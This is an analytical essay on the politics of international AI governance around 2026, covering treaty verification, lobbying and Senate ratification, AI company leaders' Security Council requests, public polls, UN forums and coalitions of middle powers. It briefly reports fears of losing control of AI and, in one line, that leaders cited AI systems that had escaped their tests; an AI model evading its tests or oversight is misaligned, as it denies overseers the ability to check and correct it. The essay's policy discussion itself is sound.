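Some researchers think states could already verify enough. MIRI researchers believe that their draft agreement would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it in 2025, but that it lacked political will. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* similarly concludes that governments could probably verify many agreements, even very soon, if they had substantial political will and some help from the countries under inspection. But it also finds that most of the methods still need years of research.

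These claims are compatible because the methods available now are effective but intrusive. Governments could put foreign inspectors in every large data centre and turn off any chips they could not check. This would catch many violations, but it would bring the inspectors close to the most valuable secrets of companies and armed forces. Leaders would accept that only if they were very worried about AI. Better equipment would make checks less intrusive and easier to accept, so the lack of political will is partly a technical problem.

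How much checking a treaty needs also depends on what it limits. Coe and Vaynman point out that limiting a country to one hundred nuclear weapons takes less monitoring than limiting it to zero, because a few hidden weapons would matter less. Similarly, the United States and China could tolerate some cheating on an agreement to declare their largest data centres, and they could do much of the checking by satellite. MIRI's ban has to work almost perfectly because MIRI thinks that a single superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone. But leaders who shared this belief would have little reason to cheat, so close monitoring matters most when a government fears that its rival does not share it.

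Verification does not seem to have stopped the two governments so far, since neither has proposed a limit on frontier AI for inspectors to check. If verification were the obstacle, their negotiators should have got stuck over inspections, as the Americans and Soviets did over missiles in the early 1980s. Weisiger (2024) argues more broadly in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that scholars need to ask why rivals negotiate at all before they ask how to enforce an agreement.

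But this evidence is flawed because governments may not propose limits they think they couldn't check. Amodei likewise doubted a pause because he thought it would be very hard to enforce. Coe and Vaynman think the difficulty of checking compliance also often underlies domestic opposition to arms control. Hawks can say that the other side will cheat, and nobody can reassure them while both sides refuse thorough inspections.

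A joint trial would help show which explanation is right. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programmes, and tests in which experts try to defeat the equipment. The United States and China could test sensors on a small cluster without limiting any developer or opening a working data centre to inspectors. The trial would cost a tiny fraction of the estimated $6.4 billion spent on the Horinger site. If either government refused even this, its objection would probably not be that verification is too difficult.

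## Do companies and domestic politics stand in the way?

A leader who wants an agreement and has found a way to check it can still fail to deliver it because people at home reject it. The political scientist Robert Putnam gave the standard account of this problem in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), where he described diplomacy as a "two-level game". A leader bargains with foreign governments on one level and, on the other, with the legislators, ministries and interest groups whose consent the deal needs.

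### What a leader can get accepted at home

Putnam calls all the agreements that would gain enough support in a country its "win-set". Two governments can make a lasting deal only if it lies in both win-sets. Groups that do well without an agreement have little reason to compromise, so they make the win-set smaller. Many American AI companies and their investors are such groups, because they profit from the technology now and a treaty would restrict them. A small win-set can help a negotiator, who can say that a tougher text would never pass at home. But if the other side doubts that any text would pass, it may not offer anything.

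Ratification rules can also block a treaty that most American senators support. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 72 of the 100 senators would accept a duty to report AI incidents to other countries. Only 58 would also require developers to pass a test before releasing a model, and 40 would accept a cap on computing power. A treaty needs 67 votes if every senator is present, so only the first version could pass. The second would have a majority, but even as an ordinary law it would fall short of the 60 votes usually needed to end debate in the Senate.

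Treaties have failed in the US Senate because they fell short of the required two-thirds majority. The nuclear test ban treaty got 48 votes in 1999. A convention on the rights of disabled people got 61 in 2012, although its drafters had drawn heavily on American law. No party has held 67 of the 100 seats since the 1960s, so a treaty needs support from both parties. Presidents can get around this requirement, as Richard Nixon did in 1972 when he submitted an interim agreement with the Soviet Union on nuclear missiles to both houses of Congress, where it needed only ordinary majorities. An AI agreement that created new legal duties for companies would still need Congress's approval, because a president can impose few such duties alone.

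No AI treaty has reached the Senate, however. Putnam points out that a leader can refuse a deal that people at home would have accepted, and Trump rejects international control of AI outright. The two-thirds rule may discourage other governments from making concessions, but it is not what stops the United States from negotiating.

In China, ratification is hardly an obstacle, since the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress approves what the party's leaders send it. The bargaining happens earlier and mostly in private, among the armed forces, provinces that compete for AI companies, and the ministries responsible for growth, censorship and security. Xi could very probably get a limit on frontier models ratified if he wanted one, so the lack of a Chinese proposal reflects the leadership's preferences more than domestic constraints.

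The EU has more points at which an agreement can be blocked. The European Parliament and the member governments must approve it, and national parliaments must ratify it too if it covers powers that the member states have kept. In 2016 the Belgian region of Wallonia delayed the signing of the EU's trade deal with Canada. France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose AI models in November 2023, while the French developer Mistral lobbied against them. The EU adopted binding rules anyway, in a softer form. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries called for binding safety measures in September 2026. Neither the United States nor China supported them.

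### Why governments depend on AI companies

Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that business has a privileged position in politics even when it does no lobbying. Officials need growth and jobs to stay in office, and both depend on companies' decisions to invest. A minister considering a limit on AI will think about the investment it might drive away, even without pressure from the industry.

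Officials have good economic reason to worry about this. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in computing equipment and software accounted for 92% of American growth in the first half of 2025, although it made up only about 4% of the economy. That figure overstates AI's contribution, because much of the equipment was imported and other industries might have grown faster without the boom. But *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press analysis published by ABC News, calls AI a major driver of recent growth and reports that Trump has made deals with technology companies that tie the economy more closely to their success.

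Governments also depend on the companies for knowledge. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests some frontier models for the American government, but no general law requires developers to submit them. The companies own or rent most of the computing power needed to study these systems, and they can pay researchers far more than governments can. To find out whether a proposed rule is practical, officials will often have to ask the companies it would restrict.

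This dependence can lead to regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy. Fifteen mentioned companies' power to set the agenda, and 13 mentioned advocacy such as lobbying. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to weak rules, no rules, or rules that overemphasized some goals. These are the impressions of a small sample, so they show how companies might influence policy, but not how much they do.

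Regulatory capture can also produce strict rules. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that established firms often want regulation because it keeps competitors out. *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (Axios, 2026) and *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) both report that OpenAI and Anthropic face this criticism, because smaller rivals might struggle to keep up with the rules the two companies support. The criticism is weaker where a law exempts small companies. California's frontier AI law of 2025, for example, reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

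### Money, elections and state laws

American companies must disclose what they spend on federal lobbying, and political groups disclose their donors. The disclosed sums for AI have grown quickly.

| Who | Amount | What for |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | More than $26 million in 2025 | Federal lobbying on all subjects |
| OpenAI | About $3 million in 2025, up from $1.76 million in 2024 | Federal lobbying on all subjects |
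| Anthropic | About $3 million in 2025, up from $0.72 million in 2024 | Federal lobbying on all subjects |
| Leading the Future, a political group whose donors include the investors Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | $125 million raised in 2025 | Candidates who favour light national rules over state laws |
| Meta | $65 million planned for 2026 | State elections |
| Anthropic | $20 million given in February 2026 | Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards |

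The lobbying totals include spending on copyright, chip exports and government contracts, and hardly any of the money went to lobbying about a treaty. The election money is more revealing because its purpose is clearer. Anthropic's donation was large, but Leading the Future had raised about six times as much for the other side. None of this proves that the money changed a vote, but the money can still have an effect if legislators avoid a subject because they expect well-funded opponents.

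The companies' opponents have also won in Congress. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, as part of a budget bill. Supporters said that 50 different sets of state laws would slow the industry. On 1 July the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1, after state officials of both parties, child safety groups and musicians objected. A second attempt, through the annual defence bill, failed that December. Trump then signed an executive order that set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened some of their federal broadband funding.

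Whether Congress overrides state AI laws affects what the United States could offer in international negotiations. California and New York passed laws on frontier models in 2025, but states can't make treaties. If Congress overrides these laws without replacing them, American negotiators will have no domestic rules to build on. If it replaces them with a strong national law, negotiators could propose rules that American companies already have to follow.

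Amodei called for a law of this kind in June 2026. Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models* reports that he wanted mandatory third-party testing and government power to "block or deter deployment" of models with unacceptable risks. The effect of such a law would depend largely on how it defined an unacceptable risk and who had to prove it. If the government had to convince a court before it could stop a release, an American negotiator could promise other countries much less than if developers had to show that their models were safe.

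### What Altman and Amodei asked the Security Council for

Leaders of AI companies have asked the UN for regulation, so the companies are not simply obstructing it. On 23 September 2026, Altman addressed the Security Council in New York and Amodei joined by video. France had convened the meeting, the Council's first on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026). Altman said that "we could lose control of the future to AI", and Amodei said that AI could endanger all of humanity if people managed it poorly.

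Amodei proposed that governments start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that he also asked them to work out how to verify what models can do and to set common standards for testing. Open Magazine's *Sam Altman, Dario Amodei Urge AI Safeguards at UN* (2026) adds that he wanted ways to report serious incidents. Altman asked for international standards, "accurate and speedy" incident reports, and secure channels for sharing them, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026).

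| Request | Who made it | Would it limit frontier models? |
|---|---|---|
| A ban on using AI to make biological weapons | Amodei | It would forbid one use of them |
| Common standards, including for tests of misuse and loss of control | Both | Only if governments made developers meet them |
| Ways to verify what models can do | Amodei | Not by itself |
| Reports of serious incidents | Both | No |
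| Secure channels for sharing incidents | Altman | No |

The ban is the only item that is clearly a prohibition, and the Biological Weapons Convention already covers such weapons. The ban could still add something if it required governments to make developers block this kind of help. None of the four reports mentions a request to cap capability or computing power, halt any kind of training, or bind developers by treaty. Altman did urge developers to refrain voluntarily from building systems whose safety they could not adequately assure.

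Altman had suggested stronger institutions before. In New Delhi that February, he proposed a body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). That agency inspects nuclear sites under legally binding agreements. In July he called for a US-led forum that would make AI available to countries and companies that follow its rules, as SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports. Access to AI would give governments a reason to join, but the reward would be the products of companies like OpenAI. China would be unlikely to accept American leadership of the forum.

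Council members disagreed. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said the company heads were right. Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, said that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or "constrain it with new global governance structure". Two of the most valuable American AI companies had asked for international rules, and their own government rejected the request at the same meeting. The Chinese ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against technological cliques and recommended open-source models.

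### Did they mean it?

The simplest reading is that both men believe what they said. Anthropic has held a similar position for years. In *AI Safety and Corporate Power*, Clark (2023), one of its founders, told the Security Council about the dangers of AI and the political power of the companies developing it. Calling for rules also carried a risk. After Amodei published an essay on 12 September asking companies to slow down, Trump called the danger a "hoax", singled him out by name and reminded AI companies of the government's criminal and regulatory powers. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

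Altman's record is less consistent. He asked the Senate for a licensing agency in 2023. In May 2025, Lima-Strong (2025) described him in *Transcript* as one of several executives at a hearing who urged senators to take a hands-off approach. He told the hearing that winning would require regulation that "does not slow us down", according to Fortune (2025). He may have changed his mind as the models improved. But the political mood had also changed, and ABC News noted that both companies released new models in the week or so after they began calling for a slower pace.

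A more suspicious reading is that the companies were acting in their own interest. Both were preparing to sell shares to the public, and the Associated Press found experts who thought they wanted to look like cautious market leaders and set the terms of their own oversight. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that already exist, such as the use of AI in war. But a company trying to attract investors has reason not to tell them that its product might endanger humanity and that governments should be able to stop its sale.

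It is also possible that the companies want limits only if their rivals face them too, as in a stag hunt. OpenAI's representatives said they had talked to Anthropic and Google about pausing development. American competition law makes such talks risky, because an agreement among rivals to hold back a product can be illegal. Mills reports that Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed an exemption in July 2026, but only for sharing information about threats, which would not obviously cover a joint pause. A government rule would solve the problem, but Altman denied that OpenAI needed one to slow down and told the Council that the company was not locked in a race.

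These readings predict different behaviour once a law is drafted. A company that feared the technology and its rivals would want strong enforcement, because weak enforcement would let competitors cheat. A company that mainly wanted to look responsible would support standards in general, then weaken the clauses that could delay its own products. A company that wanted to keep competitors out would favour expensive paperwork and oppose exemptions for small firms. Amodei's call for a power to block models would be more credible if Anthropic still backed it once legislators had drafted the clause. Spending money and time lobbying for an international agreement, in Washington as well as New York, would be better evidence than another speech.

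Supporters of AI regulation may not need pure motives. The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because the bans brought them customers. A similar coalition could produce a useful AI rule, but legislators would have to judge each clause by its effects, regardless of who proposed it.

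Other parts of the industry openly oppose new rules. Roytburg reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the fears overblown, and Axios reports that he told foreign ministers the worst outcome was to be "left behind". Nvidia sells chips to nearly every developer, so a cap on computing power would hurt it more directly than it would hurt a company that already had a leading model. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, blamed the calls for a slowdown on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". His side of the industry has had much more influence over this administration than Altman and Amodei have. Trump may also already agree with that side, in which case his own beliefs matter more than lobbying.

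### What the public wants

Polls find large majorities for regulation in general. The size depends on the question:

| Poll | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, published April 2025, US adults | Whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI, or not far enough | 58% not far enough, 21% too far |
| Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 2025, US adults | Whether to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or to develop it as fast as possible even with fewer rules | 80% keep the rules, 9% develop as fast as possible |
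| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025, US adults | When developers should build superhuman AI | 64% not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never |
| YouGov for the campaign group ControlAI, January 2025, British adults | Whether to ban the development of AI that is smarter than humans | 60% in favour |

The last two polls come from groups that campaign for a ban, and the Future of Life Institute's 64% combines people who would delay superhuman AI with people who would never allow it. The Pew and Gallup results point in the same direction, and neither organisation campaigns for a ban. None of the poll questions mentions a treaty or a specific trade-off, such as slower growth or a Chinese lead. Someone who wants safety rules might reject an agreement that let Chinese inspectors into American data centres.

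Concern can also be widespread without being strong. Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words, and in 2025 very few named AI. A voter who tells a pollster that AI needs stricter rules may still choose a candidate based on prices or immigration. All four polls predate September 2026, when the warnings became front-page news, so people may now feel more strongly.

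### The campaigns for a ban

ControlAI has tried to use this concern to put pressure on legislators, briefing them one at a time. By December 2025 more than 100 British parliamentarians, including members of the devolved legislatures, had backed its campaign. This was a small minority, since the two houses at Westminster alone have more than 1,400 members, but a large one for such a new subject. In the statement they supported, they warned that superintelligence would threaten national and global security, but they called only for binding British regulation of the most powerful systems, not a treaty or a worldwide ban. A year later Britain still had no such law.

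The group's founder wants to go further. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, published on the day of the Security Council meeting, Miotti (2026) argued that governments should act now and not wait for "another warning shot". In the United States, the lawmakers who took the danger most seriously in 2025 proposed national measures. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would have required developers to submit advanced systems to a Department of Energy testing programme and fined them at least $1 million a day for releasing a system without doing so.

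A treaty is harder to campaign for than a national law. The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups with a lot at stake often defeat large groups whose members each have little at stake. An AI company can lose billions from one clause, so it pays people to read every draft. A lower risk of extinction is an enormous benefit, but it goes to everyone, including people who did nothing to support the treaty. Nobody can point to the catastrophe that a treaty prevented. Much of the benefit would also go to foreigners and people not yet born, who can't vote for the senators who approved the treaty.

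Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tested the wider claim in 2014 on 1,779 questions of American policy. After accounting for what wealthy people and organised groups wanted, they found that the preferences of average citizens had almost no independent effect on policy. Critics replied that rich and average Americans agree on most questions, so average citizens often get the policy they want anyway. The 99–1 vote on state AI laws shows that legislators will defy much of the industry when enough organised groups object. But those groups were defending laws that already protected children, artists and consumers in their own states. An AI treaty does not yet have supporters who would lose something that specific if the Senate rejected it.

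## Can the UN or a coalition of willing states make the rules?

Most countries have no frontier developer to protect, so their governments would give up less under strict rules than the American and Chinese governments would. In September 2026 the leaders of about 20 of these countries publicly asked for tighter control of frontier AI. But no institution could make their request legally binding on the United States and China, which build the most capable models.

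Roberts, Hine, Taddeo and Floridi (2024), in *Global AI governance*, distinguish two obstacles to cooperation. They call rivalry between states a first-order problem. The second-order problem is that international institutions often work too badly to help states overcome it. Governments could therefore want compatible rules on AI and still fail to make them.

### Why existing forums get stuck

The UN Security Council can impose legal duties on every member state, including those that disagree. In 2004, its Resolution 1540 required all states to pass laws to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other private groups. A similar resolution could in principle require every government to make its AI developers test their models and report serious incidents.

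Such a resolution would need nine of the Council's 15 votes, and would fail if the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France voted against it. The American delegate rejected new governance structures when the Council discussed AI on 23 September 2026, so a veto would be very likely. Russia could also block a resolution that the United States and China both supported, even though Russia has no leading frontier AI developer.

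Other forums give every member a veto by requiring consensus. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, the main standing forum for arms treaties, has 65 members. It last negotiated a treaty, on nuclear tests, in the 1990s. India blocked the final text, so Australia took it to the General Assembly.

Supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates sales of conventional weapons between countries, also turned to a majority vote when consensus failed. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the text at a conference that required consensus. A few days later the General Assembly adopted it with more than 150 votes in favour and three against. But the United States signed without ratifying, and Russia never signed. A majority could adopt an AI treaty in the same way without American or Chinese support, but it would not bind either country unless that country joined.

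Gridlock therefore explains less than it seems to. The United States and China don't need a UN forum to negotiate with each other, and the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit nuclear missiles without one. When Washington and Beijing backed each other's resolutions on AI in 2024, the General Assembly adopted both without a vote. The institutions' weakness better explains why the other 190 or so governments can't make up for the lack of an agreement between these two.

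### One central body or many?

In spring 2023 Sam Altman and two other founders of OpenAI proposed a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence, and António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, soon supported the idea. Less than a year later, *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reported that the search for a single institution had faded and predicted that a set of overlapping bodies, known as a regime complex, would emerge instead.

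Climate policy is already divided among UN treaties, a scientific panel, several funds, meetings of the largest economies and a network of cities. The paper argues that AI needs a similar division of labour, because governments have to build scientific understanding, set standards, share the benefits and protect collective security at the same time. Every state may need to take part in discussions of access, while a few countries with capable testers could agree on test methods much faster. They can also start without a treaty. According to the paper, treaties would be impossible for many AI issues in the short and medium term.

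The drawback is that no one is responsible for identifying what all these bodies have left out. Governments can also go "forum shopping", taking an issue to whichever body is most likely to favor them, or founding a new one. China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization and Altman's later idea of a US-led forum could pull countries in opposite directions. The paper cites cyberspace as a warning of how badly rules can fragment when the major powers disagree.

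*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) compares a single central body with several separate ones. A central body can have more political weight and leaves less room for forum shopping, and a small country can more easily afford to send experts to one organisation than to ten. But it may be slow to set up and hard to change, and the more countries and subjects it has to include, the weaker its rules are likely to be.

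Roberts and colleagues prefer strengthening existing institutions to creating a new central authority, which they consider less realistic. This makes sense for most uses of AI, since a hospital regulator and a copyright office have little reason to share an international body. It is less convincing for the risk of extinction, where a single gap could matter more than all the other rules. If three organisations regulate models on the market but none regulates models that companies use in-house, a developer can lose control of a system without breaking any of their rules. A central body with one narrow task, such as inspecting the largest training runs, would avoid some of the problems of an agency for all AI.

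### The leaders' call of September 2026

Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway and President Alexander Stubb of Finland launched a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" on 21 September 2026. A few days earlier, Støre had explained his concern to a Norwegian news agency, saying that the government would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products (Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026)).

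The text, as published in President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), contains three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and give countries in every region access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
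3. UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

On the day of the launch, the Finnish president's website listed 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. A day later, the Dutch government's copy listed 21 countries, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The signatories included Germany and Spain, but also countries outside Europe such as Canada, Australia, Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. The list remained open to other leaders.

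The call binds nobody. Its text does not contain the word "binding", although some press reports described it as a demand for binding oversight. The leaders asked for "mandatory" testing without promising to pass laws to require it, although the EU members among them already apply the AI Act. They asked other governments only to explore the idea of a new institution.

The proposal to meet when a model crosses a threshold is the most original part. It would give governments an agreed moment to act, which they lacked during the incidents that summer. Governments would first have to agree on the thresholds, and scientists cannot yet do that with any confidence. Someone would also have to find out that a model inside a private laboratory had crossed one and be free to tell foreign governments.

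Seven weeks later, France, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed a follow-up in Paris. Ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, also signed, as did several research and campaign groups. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) has more practical detail than the September text. The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including loss of control. They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository.

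The signatories also promised strict compliance with safety standards, but only those that national authorities set or recognise. Where a country has no such standards, this adds nothing to what a company already has to do. The French version, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists verification among the urgent priorities, while the Canadian version omits the word. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth. Google, Meta and the Chinese developers were not among the first signatories.

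### Singapore's convention and Britain's compact

On 26 September, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, raised an option closer to law when he told the General Assembly that governments should consider, among other ideas, a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". He thought superpower rivalry and the money at stake for companies made it too late to call for a halt. He wanted tests before release, clear limits on what autonomous systems may do, and ways to intervene when they misbehave. According to *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026), he also suggested an institution that could do for AI some of what the IAEA and the International Telecommunication Union do in their fields. President Erdoğan of Turkey also called for a common legal framework.

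A UN framework convention on AI would bind every state that ratified it, but it is much less certain what it would require of them. The United States and China both joined the UN's 1992 climate convention, largely because it set general aims and procedures but no binding national limits on emissions. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol added binding limits, but it set none for China, and the United States never ratified it. An AI convention could follow the same course, with nearly every country joining but the countries leading AI development not bound by any limits.

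A framework treaty could still be useful because its members would meet regularly, receive reports and have a procedure for adding rules later. If opinion in Washington or Beijing changed, negotiators would not have to begin by arguing about who should attend. But the Kyoto Protocol, which added emissions targets to the climate convention, did not come into force until 2005, 14 years after talks on the convention began, and frontier AI has changed a great deal in much less time.

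Britain plans to use a smaller forum, the G20 group of major economies, which it will chair in 2027. Andy Burnham began offering the country as an honest broker in September (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*), and in November he announced a "Manchester Compact" meant for the G20. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office asks for human oversight, quick reports of incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

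The announcement does not specify a legal form for the compact. G20 declarations are not treaties, so the compact would bind nobody unless governments turned it into a treaty or wrote it into their own laws. The G20 has the advantage of including the United States, China and India, but it normally works by consensus, so Trump's government could insist on weaker wording or refuse to sign. A refusal would not necessarily stop the other members. In November 2025 the United States boycotted the G20 summit in Johannesburg, and the countries there adopted a declaration anyway.

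| Initiative | Backers | Would it bind anyone? | The United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' call, 21 September 2026 | 20 countries and the European Commission at launch | No | Neither had signed at launch |
| UN framework convention, proposed 26 September 2026 | Singapore | Yes, states that ratified it | Both could join |
| Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | Six governments and ten companies at launch | No | Neither signed at launch, but some American companies did |
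| Manchester Compact, planned for 2027 | Britain | Not as a G20 declaration | Both belong to the G20 |

### What a coalition could do without the leaders

Medium-sized powers can cooperate on AI without a treaty. Britain and Norway agreed on 12 November to share methods for testing advanced systems and to look for ways their international initiatives could reinforce each other. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that the agreement creates no rights or obligations under international or domestic law. To influence American or Chinese developers, though, a coalition would need to control something those developers want.

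A coalition of willing states can control access to its own markets. The EU already makes foreign companies meet its safety duties if they sell models in Europe, and a larger group of countries could all require the same tests and refuse models that failed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer expects to earn $50 billion next year, $10 billion of it in the coalition's countries. It would accept a testing rule that cost it $2 billion to keep those sales, but it would leave those markets rather than accept a limit on capability that cost it $20 billion.

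The developer could also sell an older, approved model in those countries and its newest model everywhere else. Controlling market access is therefore a fairly good way to require tests and incident reports, but a poor way to stop dangerous research.

The American government could retaliate as well. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and restrictions on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. Such measures would hurt some coalition members more than others, so threatening them might also divide the coalition.

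Some coalition members have leverage over the chip supply chain. ASML, which makes chip-printing machines, is based in the Netherlands and gets essential parts from German companies. Both countries' leaders signed the September call. Holland High Tech's *Government launches international AI strategy* (2026) cites the Netherlands' strong chip industry as one reason the country could play a leading role alongside like-minded countries. A coalition could in theory supply ASML's machines only to chip makers whose customers accepted safety rules.

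This would be extremely hard in practice. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, which make most of the advanced chips and much of the other equipment and materials, had not signed the call. ASML's machines contain American components, so Washington also has leverage over the company. Refusing to sell new machines would not affect chips developers already own. The Netherlands also has little left to withhold from China, since it has never allowed ASML to ship its most advanced machines there.

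European countries also depend on the companies they might try to restrain. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic switched off two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all users after an American export-control decision. Aerdts (2026), the Dutch state secretary for the digital economy, confirmed to parliament that Dutch and European users had abruptly lost access, with no say in the decision and no right of appeal. The incident could strengthen the case for European independence in AI, but it also shows that a coalition would risk losing access to American models in a dispute with the United States. According to NL Digital Government, the Dutch government's international strategy, published a few weeks later, says the Netherlands must reduce its dependence on other countries.

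Shared testing is the easiest of the three levers to use, but also the weakest. Burnham has offered other countries the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute, which had promised to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 met in Miami. If several countries accepted the same tests, a developer would have a reason to cooperate because it would not have to repeat them for each government. Countries without their own experts would also no longer have to rely on companies' assurances.

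However, companies can refuse to give testers access unless a law requires it, and testers cannot stop a release. The institute also said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, as reported in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Governments can have good reason to act when a model fails a test, but passing does not establish that the model is safe.

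### What poorer states want from a bargain

Many governments worry that they will be shut out of AI altogether. After the first AI summit in 2023, a University of Cambridge commentary noted that most of the world had been absent and warned against a club of wealthy countries "doing AI" while others have it done to them. All 193 UN members could take part in the Global Dialogue in July 2026. Guterres called there for "locked-in access" for developing countries, according to the think tank Brookings.

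The support of developing countries matters because their coalition, the Group of 77, has more than 130 members, about two-thirds of the General Assembly. They could also host data centres for companies that wanted to avoid stricter rules elsewhere. A treaty that gave developing countries nothing would probably fail to win their votes and might leave developers with places to avoid its rules.

The natural bargain is for poorer states to accept safety rules in return for access to the technology. The signatories of the September call moved a little way towards this by saying that stronger oversight should not widen the gap in access, and by asking for expertise and trusted evaluation in every region. Balakrishnan likewise said that a lasting agreement must give every state a meaningful stake, not only those with the best models or the most money.

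But the safest kinds of access leave a country dependent on the supplier. If a government can only use a model through its developer's servers, the developer can block dangerous requests and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. It can also withdraw the model for commercial or political reasons, as European users learned in June. If the government gets a copy of the model's weights, nobody can cut off its access or recall the model if it proves dangerous. Guterres's phrase presumably means access that suppliers cannot take away at will, but a safety regulator would want to keep the power to withdraw a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) identified this as a problem of institutional design soon after the first summit, and governments have not solved it.

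Negotiators could offer other, less risky benefits, such as cheap computing power for universities, training for local experts, or older models that have already passed tests. But most of the best models and chips belong to American and Chinese companies, so a coalition without those two countries would have little frontier technology to share. Chinese developers already give away capable models without requiring anyone to join a safety treaty, so governments have less reason to accept inspections in exchange for a model.

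Adding access to the agenda could also make an agreement slower and vaguer. Far more countries joined at the New Delhi summit, which focused heavily on development, than at Bletchley, but they did not commit to limits on frontier models. Leaving access out would be quicker only if the countries that still took part could control the danger by themselves. They could perhaps limit the few most expensive training runs, but they would need nearly every country to help control misuse of models that people can run anywhere.

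### Did international AI governance die early?

In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Anton Leicht argues that agreements made before dangerous systems appear are nearly impossible. The United States, he writes, can regulate its own companies whenever it wants, so it needs little from other countries on AI. It would reject a Chinese proposal and distrust anyone who supported one. Medium-sized powers know and care less about AI than the two leaders, have no leverage over them, and might seem to be slowing them down in order to catch up.

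Leicht also thinks diplomacy is too slow, because governments keep finding new reasons to care about AI and each one can undo earlier compromises. A negotiation that begins with experts on deepfakes may end with defence ministers who don't trust what those experts agreed. His example is the EU AI Act, which started as technical consumer regulation and nearly failed once heads of government began to see AI as a matter of economic power. He expects leaders to make narrow deals quickly in response to particular events, and wants researchers to have simple proposals ready.

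He wrote before the initiatives of 2026, which have so far mostly supported his central point, since none of them binds the United States or China. The September call was also a reaction to events, since its signatories cited AI systems that had escaped their tests. But his description of medium-sized powers now looks too harsh. Britain has a respected testing institute, and more than 20 leaders cared enough about frontier AI to sign a statement that the American president plainly opposed.

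His point about American interests is also incomplete. Congress can regulate OpenAI but not a laboratory in Hangzhou, so an American government that feared losing control of AI would want something from China that no domestic law could provide. The Trump administration already seeks foreign help with chip controls and has agreed to an incident channel with Beijing. It may still reject a treaty, but its lack of interest depends on its beliefs about the danger, which could change.

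Even the AI Act does not fully support his argument. The late change of priorities that almost stopped the law from passing also produced its rules for frontier models, which were not in the original 2021 proposal. Slow negotiations can address new dangers if governments leave the text open long enough and are willing to reopen it.

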